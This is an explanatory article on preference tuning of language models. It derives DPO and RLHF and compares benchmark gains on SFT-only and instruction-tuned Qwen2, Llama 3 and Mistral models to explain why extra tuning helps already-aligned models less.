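# Why extra preference tuning helps already-aligned models less

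## What preference tuning does

Preference tuning trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on comparisons between answers. A person, or a second model standing in for a person, picks the better of two answers to the same request. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen answer and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Developers use the method to make models more helpful, safer and better at following instructions. Part of its appeal is that people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one.

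Most chat models go through preference tuning before release, and outside researchers often tune a released model again on their own data. This extra tuning tends to improve a finished chat model less than it does a lightly trained one, and researchers disagree about why.

### From base model to chat model

Few developers let outsiders see every stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage for its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The 7-billion-parameter version for ordinary chat, Olmo 3 Instruct, is therefore a convenient example.

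Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 50 billion more to learn to handle long documents. The result of pretraining is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, stresses that a base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

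Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text predictor into a model that responds to prompts. The institute collected example answers to about 2.15 million prompts and trained the model to imitate them. Olmo 3 Instruct had a head start because it began this stage from a sibling model already trained to imitate long worked reasoning.

Preference tuning followed, on about 260,000 pairs of answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 models, and another 10,000 pairs came from multi-turn conversations. For the remaining 125,000, the institute labeled the answer from Qwen3 32B as better and the answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as worse, without comparing them.

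The last stage was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. "Checkable" doesn't fully describe the tasks used for Olmo 3 Instruct, since roughly 50,000 of its 172,000 prompts were general chat, which a language model scored.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
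|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints, such as a word limit) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, adjusted for length) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

These scores, which Ettinger and colleagues averaged over three runs, show that a single training stage can affect skills unevenly. Preference tuning doubled the chat score but hardly changed the IFEval score. Reinforcement learning then raised the maths and instruction-following scores, but lowered the chat score somewhat and the recall score more.

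Other developers order the stages differently. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model family from Swiss public institutions that went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of SFT and preference tuning, collecting new preference data each time (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Repeated rounds are normal in production, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

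An "already-aligned" model here is one that has been through SFT and at least one stage of preference tuning. Olmo 3 first meets this definition at the checkpoint after SFT. The history of most other models is less clear. "Instruct" or "Chat" in a model's name does not indicate how many rounds it went through or what the preferences were. Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come without their data and recipes, and that outsiders can reach the most capable models only through a company's interface. *Represented but misread* (2026) sought to trace a change through each step of post-training, but only three of its base models, two from the Olmo line and one Apertus, came with a checkpoint for every stage.

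### From a pair of answers to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, *x*, the answer a judge chose, *y_w* (for "winner"), and the answer the judge rejected, *y_l*. For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." One answer might be "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air bounces the blue part around most, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." The other might be "Rayleigh scattering intensity varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength." Both are true, and a judge would probably pick the first. The pair doesn't record why the judge chose that answer, and it usually doesn't record how close the choice was. Meta, however, asked its annotators to grade the strength of each preference on four levels, then trained only on the pairs in the top two.

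To learn from such pairs, developers need a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward *r(x, y)*, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_w))}{\exp(r(x,y_w)) + \exp(r(x,y_l))} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

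Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two steps. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores reproduce the recorded preferences. They then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for straying:

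$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy, π, is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy shifts probability towards answers that the reference model rarely gave. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

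This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives this line by line in *Lecture 6*. Merging the reward into the logarithm turns the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the right-hand side.

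Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 5 the solution splits them about 55 to 45, with β = 1 about 73 to 27, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 to 1. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so an answer that the reference model almost never produces needs a very large reward to become common.

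### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious. It needs a second network, and it needs fresh answers from the policy throughout training. Nor can developers simply compute the exact solution, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

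The awkward term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so when this expression replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the policy and the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible under that formula, which means minimising

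$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ_θ(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference. θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. DPO uses no reward model and doesn't need the policy to generate text during training, which largely explains why it spread so quickly among groups with modest budgets.

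As in RLHF, β must be chosen. Lambert notes that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it drift and over-optimise. Meta used 0.1 for Llama 3. The Apertus team used 25 in one run, but with a loss that adjusts for answer length, so the two values are on different scales.

### The implicit reward

The quantity that DPO puts in the place of a reward has its own name, the implicit reward:

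$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is positive for answers that tuning has made more likely and negative for answers it has made less likely. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer five times as probable as before and the rejected answer half as probable, their implicit rewards are 0.16 and −0.07. The gap of 0.23 corresponds to a 56% chance of preferring the chosen answer. Reaching 73% would take a 22,000-fold shift in the ratio of the two probabilities. A change of about 3% per token over 300 tokens is enough to produce that shift, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

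The implicit reward also determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive for the loss, one term raises the probability of the chosen answer y_w and another lowers that of the rejected answer y_l. Both terms are weighted by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). This weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected answer, and it approaches zero as the reward favours the chosen answer more strongly. When a round begins, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half.

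When a developer uses an already-aligned model as the new reference, as is standard, each pair in the extra round again starts at a preference probability of one half, even if earlier tuning had already instilled that preference. The earlier preferences are built into the reference and can be recovered by comparing the aligned model with its predecessor, using β log(π_aligned/π_before). The result is the model's prior reward. If both rounds reached their exact solutions, the two rewards would add up, each divided by its own β. Calculating a prior reward requires the earlier checkpoint, which developers do not always publish. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no released base model.

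The implicit reward can reliably compare only answers to the same prompt, because the β log Z(x) term has dropped out. Lambert also warns that the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers can widen while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Meta added a term to its loss to counteract this.

### Who writes the answers

The formulas don't specify where the two answers in a pair come from. Pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if other models or people did. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate this from the offline/online distinction, which is about whether the dataset stays fixed during training. Off-policy pairs can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy pairs directly address the answers it actually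 gives, including its characteristic mistakes.

Real preference datasets range from off-policy to on-policy. Olmo 3's pairs are off-policy because their answers come from Qwen and other outside models. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the SFT model about to be tuned, so its pairs start on-policy and gradually become less so as tuning changes the model. Meta showed annotators answers from two different in-house models and trained mainly on the newest batches, reasoning that these were closer to what the current model would write.

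Xu and colleagues used only on-policy pairs for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. At each step, the current model wrote 12 answers to a prompt, a judge model scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became the pair. The team also compared on-policy and off-policy pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using 8 answers per prompt. Off-policy pairs barely changed the IFEval score (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while on-policy pairs raised it to 86.1. A different judge scored each set, which may explain part of the difference, but six points is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

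### Three chat benchmarks

Much of the evidence on preference tuning comes from three tests of open-ended chat. In each test, a language model, called an LLM judge, grades the answers instead of people, and it has its own biases.

AlpacaEval 2 gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer to each instruction is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means the model is level with its opponent. Because the judge favours longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers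 were as long as the opponent's. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts selected from real user requests. In the original version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, and the score is again a win rate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the test, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of about $20 per model.

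MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 questions that each have a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer, and the model's score is the average grade. A half-point gain on MT-Bench therefore has no direct equivalent in win rate on the other two benchmarks.

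## How gains differ by starting model

Running the same preference tuning on a model that has only had SFT and on its developer's finished version can show whether earlier alignment reduces the benefit. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) did this with Qwen2, an open model family from Alibaba, in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, although their purpose was to get baselines for a new tuning method, not to compare starting models.

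### One dataset, two versions of Qwen2

Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of Qwen2. The less trained version was a base model they had trained with SFT on UltraChat-200k, a set of chat conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote. Papers usually label this kind of starting model "Base", but "SFT-only" describes it better because the model has already learned to answer prompts. The finished version was Qwen2-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained with its own SFT data and then RLHF. The preference data for both was UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. Other models wrote its answers, so the pairs were off-policy for both versions.

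Each cell below gives the score before and after DPO.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, SFT-only | 11.5 → 14.1 | 5.3 → 10.7 | 5.86 → 6.70 |
| Qwen2 7B, Instruct | 30.7 → 32.1 | 39.7 → 39.3 | 7.19 → 7.26 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, SFT-only | 4.2 → 5.6 | 0.9 → 2.6 | 4.68 → 5.03 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, Instruct | 5.3 → 8.9 | 2.4 → 4.0 | 5.05 → 5.60 |

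At 7 billion parameters, DPO doubled the SFT-only model's Arena-Hard score, a rise of 5.4 points, but had no measurable effect on the finished model, whose score fell by 0.4. Zhu and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which ran similar experiments on other models, reports 95% intervals of about one or two points either side of the score. If those intervals are a rough guide to the noise in Arena-Hard, the 0.4-point drop is well within it and the 5.4-point rise is not.

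The 1.5-billion-parameter models showed a different pattern. The Instruct version gained more than the SFT-only version on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and about the same on Arena-Hard. Win rates this low represent only a few dozen wins, so the difference between the two may be noise, but these results don't suggest that the Instruct version benefited less. It was also a much weaker model, scoring below the SFT-only 7B model on all three benchmarks before DPO. How good a model already is may therefore matter more than how many stages of training it has been through.

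Zhu and colleagues offer several guesses about the flat 7B result. Alibaba's RLHF may already have achieved what DPO could add, UltraFeedback may already have been in the Instruct model's training data, or DPO may have damaged something. The model could still improve on Arena-Hard, since their own method brought it to 49.6. In a separate dialogue experiment, they found DPO's settings hard to get right, so a better-tuned run might have helped the Instruct model more.

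### Llama 3 and Mistral

Meng and colleagues also compared SFT-only and Instruct starts, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They were testing a new method, SimPO, against DPO and seven other methods. The DPO results are below, with GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge. The last column is GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
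|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT-only | 6.2 → 18.2 | 3.3 → 15.9 | 6.6 → 7.7 | 46.3 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0 → 40.3 | 22.3 → 32.6 | 8.1 → 8.0 | 68.7 → 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT-only | 8.4 → 15.1 | 1.3 → 10.4 | 6.3 → 7.3 | 28.1 → 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 16.3 | 7.5 → 7.6 | 40.5 → 40.3 |

Whether the gain shrinks depends on the column. On MT-Bench, a full point from the SFT-only start becomes roughly nothing from the Instruct start. On Arena-Hard the gain shrinks a little for Llama and by more than half for Mistral. On AlpacaEval 2 it grows, from 12.0 to 14.3 points for Llama and from 6.7 to 9.7 for Mistral. (Points are an awkward unit for comparing models that start so far apart; log-odds would be fairer.)

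The AlpacaEval 2 result also appears with methods other than DPO. With Mistral, eight of the nine methods added more points to the Instruct model than to the SFT-only one, although with Llama the results varied by method.

MT-Bench is the weakest of the three chat tests for measuring these gains. Meng and colleagues found that it barely separated the tuning methods. They suspect that small differences in its scores are random, because the test is small and the judge grades each answer on its own. Llama-3-Instruct's drop from 8.1 to 8.0 after DPO is therefore best read as no change, rather than as evidence that DPO made it worse at conversation.

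Llama-3-Instruct lost 19 points on GSM8K in the same run that raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 14, while the SFT-only version lost 8 points on GSM8K. Extra preference tuning can evidently hurt an already-aligned model more, as well as help it less. This isn't always true, since Mistral-Instruct lost nothing on GSM8K while SFT-only Mistral lost 6 points. Averaged over six academic tests that include GSM8K, DPO raised the scores of the SFT-only models by 1.2 and 1.8 points and that of Mistral-Instruct by 0.5, but lowered that of Llama-3-Instruct by 1.0.

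### The confound in the Llama and Mistral results

Meng and colleagues trained the SFT-only models on the UltraFeedback pairs as they were. For the Instruct models, they kept the prompts but replaced the answers. Each Instruct model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a small ranking model called PairRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They did this to reduce the mismatch between the training data and what the model would write itself.

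The Instruct runs used nearly on-policy preference pairs, while the SFT-only runs used off-policy pairs, and the source of the labels also differed. If on-policy pairs work better, the table overstates how much an Instruct model gains relative to an SFT-only one.

On-policy pairs probably do work better. In the Apertus comparison by Xu and colleagues, only the on-policy pairs improved instruction following. The French company Mistral got a similar result with its Ministral 3 models. During training, the current model generated two answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), this online form of DPO aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on a fixed dataset.

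The source of the training answers could explain why the two sets of results differ. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was tuned on other models' answers and stayed flat, while Llama-3-Instruct was tuned on its own and improved a lot. But the models, labels and tuning settings also differed. Separating the effect of the starting model from that of the data would require tuning an SFT-only model on its own answers and an Instruct model on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The main table in *SimPO* includes neither run.

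Training settings could also favour one starting model over another. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference. Meng and colleagues found that this helped SFT-only Mistral, while a large β worked better in some other setups, including Llama-3-Instruct. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model has little value. They tuned the training settings for each method, which makes their comparison fairer than one that uses a single β throughout.

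### Starting before SFT

DPO does not necessarily help more when a model has had less training. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compared two true base models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, with their instruction-tuned versions, Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. "Parameter-efficient" refers to LoRA and QLoRA, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. Each experiment used five random seeds, and each run lasted 700 steps of 16 examples.

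One set of runs used the helpfulness pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. This table gives the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after training with QLoRA.

| Starting model | After SFT on the preferred answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.1 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna | 8.8 | 11.9 |

On AlpacaEval, DPO scored higher than SFT on the instruction-tuned models and lower on the base models. The paper doesn't give scores from before training, so the size of each gain is unknown. It does give them for a toxicity test, where a higher score means less toxic text. Both the base and Instruct versions of Mistral started at about 1.3. DPO on the harmlessness pairs raised the Instruct version to 3.5 and lowered the base model to −3.7. According to the paper, this is because DPO uses the model as its own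 reward model, and a model without instruction tuning is a poor reward model.

This finding concerns an earlier part of training than the Qwen2 result, though the two look like opposites. The paper describes Mistral-7B-Instruct as a product of SFT, and Vicuna is LLaMA-1 after SFT on conversations, so the finding compares models with no SFT to models with some.

Other experiments also suggest that DPO needs SFT first, at least for chat. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, applied DPO directly to the Mistral-7B base model and got a lower MT-Bench score than with SFT alone, but higher scores on several academic tests. For software vulnerability detection, *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports that DPO scored 35% higher, in relative terms, when it started from a checkpoint trained for five passes over the SFT data instead of one. This comparison also uses final scores,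 so some of the advantage presumably comes from the extra SFT itself.

DPO may thus slightly improve or even harm chat quality in a base model, improve it a lot after ordinary SFT, and often improve it less in a finished model. This pattern is inferred from experiments on different models and datasets, none of which covered all three stages.

### Thirteen benchmarks and a misleading baseline

Saeidi and colleagues also preference-tuned SFT-only Mistral and Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested the results on 13 benchmarks, a broader comparison than the Qwen2 experiment. For the Instruct runs, however, the comparison model appears to be Mistral-Instruct after additional SFT on UltraChat, while DPO started from Mistral-Instruct itself. The difference between the two scores therefore compares DPO with extra SFT, and is a poor measure of how much DPO improved its starting model.

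On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Saeidi and colleagues found that Mistral-Instruct scored 49.5 after SFT and 68.2 after DPO. They conclude that starting from an instruction-tuned model greatly improves truthfulness. But Meng and colleagues measured the same model at 66.8 before any extra training and 66.7 after DPO. The most likely explanation for the 19-point difference is that the extra SFT lowered the score and DPO barely changed it.

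On MT-Bench, the Instruct model scored 7.47 with SFT and 7.51 with DPO. Meng and colleagues report 7.5 for the untouched model, so the gain from DPO is close to zero against either baseline.

The baseline for the SFT-only model is sound. DPO raised its GSM8K score from 26.8 to 30.6 and its TruthfulQA score by one point, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one point. Its average over seven reasoning tests rose from 66.1 to 68.3. (The paper prints 65.6 for the second average, but the individual scores in that row give 68.3.) Extra data soon stopped helping even this model. All four tuning methods reached their best MT-Bench scores with 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 pairs.

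### Further training of other kinds

If finished models gain little from any further training, the cause may have little to do with preferences. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison. It collects 351,000 step-by-step procedures from web pages, on subjects from cooking to property law, and holds back 7,000 for testing. A judge model compares each generated procedure with the original and looks for a critical failure, such as a missing step that would keep the user from reaching the goal. The score is the percentage of procedures with no critical failure.

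They then ran SFT on 100,000 of the remaining procedures, starting from base models and from finished ones.

| Model | SFT on the base model | SFT on the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.0 → 33.1 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.5 → 35.2 | 35.3 → 32.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.9 → 26.1 | 30.2 → 22.1 |

All three finished models got worse, while the base models hardly changed. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because SFT trains the model to reproduce one particular text, even though any procedure that works can score well.

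Length probably explains part of the drop too. After SFT, Olmo 3 Instruct's average answer shrank from 102 tokens to 74, and the judge tends to pass longer answers. In the paper's regression for this model, each extra percentage point of length relative to the original text is associated with about 1.2% higher odds of passing. At that rate, the 28-point fall in relative length would lower the score from 30.2 to about 23.7, which is most of the drop to the observed 22.1. This estimate is rough because it treats a correlation between answers as the effect of shortening them, but it suggests that the underlying skill fell by less than eight points.

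Reinforcement learning on the same material had the opposite effect. The model earned a reward when the judge found no critical failure, with further rewards for using the right format and staying near the original length. Qwen3 4B Instruct gained 13.2 points, Qwen3 8B Instruct 10.1, and Olmo 3 7B Think, the version trained for long reasoning, 10.6. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the answers, the gains were still between 7 and 11 points. The judge passes or fails each answer instead of choosing between two, so this isn't preference tuning as such, but it does show that a finished model can improve substantially on a specific skill. General chat quality improved much less, with AlpacaEval scores rising by 0.3 to 3 points.

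Chang and colleagues also applied the same recipe, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, to checkpoints from different points in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage added 3.6 points to the checkpoint taken 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. The more capable model gained more from the same training, so capability by itself does not make gains shrink.

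### Newer experiments

Researchers still often test preference tuning on the SFT-only and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses all four models with UltraFeedback to compare tuning methods. Some other recent work varies the SFT stage instead and shows that gains can also be small for models that aren't finished chat models.

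Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 to detect paraphrases and to continue Shakespearean sonnets. DPO added only small gains to strong SFT, and they varied by task. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports the effects of DPO on several checkpoints of a model specialised in statistics. A checkpoint with balanced abilities scored about the same after DPO, with a small loss on GSM8K. Another checkpoint had improved at statistics at the expense of general ability, and DPO raised its scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science questions. Both results fit the idea that DPO helps most when a model has an obvious deficit.

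Preference tuning can also make unfinished models worse. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. DPO made this model's SFT checkpoint less accurate, although the same recipe did not harm a conventional model. During DPO, the mechanism that spreads work evenly among the experts was still running at settings meant for earlier stages. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. A lower score after DPO may therefore reflect a fault in the training setup, whatever the model's history.

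### What is solid

Among the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO raised the MT-Bench scores of SFT-only Qwen2, Mistral and Llama 3 by 0.8 to 1.1 points, but raised no Instruct version's score by more than 0.1. All three Instruct models also gained less on Arena-Hard, though Llama's still gained 10 points. On length-controlled win rate, the Instruct version gained less than the SFT-only version only for Qwen2, the one family in which both versions trained on the same pairs. Already-aligned models can still make large gains. With SimPO and a stronger reward model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it went from 51.1% to 72.4% on length-controlled win rate.

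It is less clear that earlier preference tuning causes the smaller gains. A finished model also differs from an SFT-only one in everything else its developer did, including the quality of the SFT data. Mistral-7B-Instruct may never have had preference tuning. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the Instruct models they used had been through SFT alone or full RLHF, and the parameter-efficient study treats Mistral-7B-Instruct as an SFT model. Yet its gains on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard were smaller too. If it had only SFT, good SFT can be enough to remove much of the benefit of preference tuning.

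Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building the starting models themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put a Qwen3 base model through chosen sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning before a final stage of training, so the model's full history was known. But the study balanced the earlier data between two groups with opposing preferences, and most of the resulting checkpoints favoured neither group strongly. A released chat model usually has much firmer preferences when it starts an extra round of tuning.

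## The case that most of the improvement has already been made

DPO on UltraFeedback barely improved the finished Qwen2 7B. The simplest explanation is that Alibaba's preference tuning had already made most of the improvements UltraFeedback could. Preference tuning moves probability from worse answers to better ones, so a model that already gives the better answer most of the time has little left to move.

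This explanation, called saturation here, can hold even if the new data has no flaws and the new preferences don't conflict with the old ones. A little algebra shows how quickly the gains should shrink and when they shouldn't shrink at all.

### Why equal pushes bring smaller gains

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, write *s* for 1/β, so that a larger *s* means a harder push towards reward:

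$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad R(s) = \sum_y \pi_s(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

R(s) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. To see how the policy changes as the push grows, differentiate log π_s with respect to *s*. The exponent contributes r(x, y), and the derivative of log Z(s) is R(s), so

$$\frac{d\pi_s}{ds} = \pi_s(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - R(s)\big)$$

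Answers with above-average reward gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying by the reward and summing over all answers gives the rate at which the average reward rises:

$$\frac{dR}{ds} = \sum_y \pi_s(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)^2 - R(s)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}\big(r\big)$$

As preference tuning gets stronger, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance under the current model. A little more tuning therefore helps a lot when the model's likely answers differ widely in reward, but even strong tuning helps little when they all score about the same.

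Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the model starts equally likely to give either. If each round of tuning uses the previous round's model as its reference and β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the good answer by e, or about 2.7.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
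| Gain from the round | – | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Reward variance afterwards | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The third round applies the same optimization pressure as the first but brings less than a third of the gain. Together, the three rounds are equivalent to a single round with β = 1/3, because optimization pressure towards the same reward adds up. An extra round on a finished model would then be the last part of a process that its developer had mostly completed.

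The same arithmetic also predicts small gains for very weak models. If the good answer starts at a 1% chance, the first seven rounds add 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.19, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.11 to its probability. Gains grow until the good answer is about as likely as the bad one, then shrink. This could be why reinforcement learning on how-to procedures helped the final Olmo 3 checkpoint far more than an early one. Saturation therefore doesn't imply that models with less training always gain more from further tuning.

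There are two limits to what the calculation can prove. First, the slowdown appears only in the good answer's probability, while its log-odds rise by exactly 1 in every round. Second, the result depends on the assumption about rewards. If the rewards of a model's answers followed a bell curve with no upper limit, each round of tuning would shift the whole curve up by the same amount without narrowing it. Gains must eventually shrink when there is a best answer to approach, but we can't tell from the calculation how close a given model is to it.

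The example also uses the same reward in every round. A finished model's developer tuned it on different data, so a new dataset may reward something the model still does inconsistently. Saturation is most plausible where the old and new preferences largely agree, as Zhu and colleagues suspected they did for Qwen2-Instruct and UltraFeedback.

### Training slows when answers score alike

The exact solution describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Real training takes a limited number of steps, and low reward variance also makes each step smaller.

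Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The model writes several answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to how far its reward is from the average. When all the answers earn nearly the same reward, these adjustments almost vanish. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient for a single prompt:

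$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

V is the average reward on the prompt, L is the length of the answer, γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward. Cutting the standard deviation to an eighth cuts the limit to a quarter. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the update for a whole batch, and a low-variance prompt still contributes little compared with the others in its batch.

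The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so it would apply to a finished model that answers a prompt well every time and also to a model that answers it badly every time. Razin and colleagues found many cases of the second kind. They measured the rewards of ten answers from GPT-2 and T5, two older language models, to each prompt in a benchmark of text-generation tasks. In three of the benchmark's seven datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward even though the average reward was far from the best possible. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to those prompts.

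Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random didn't fix the plateau. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, by making better answers likely enough to appear among the samples. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. So when reinforcement learning plateaus, the model may still have a great deal to learn but need to see better answers first.

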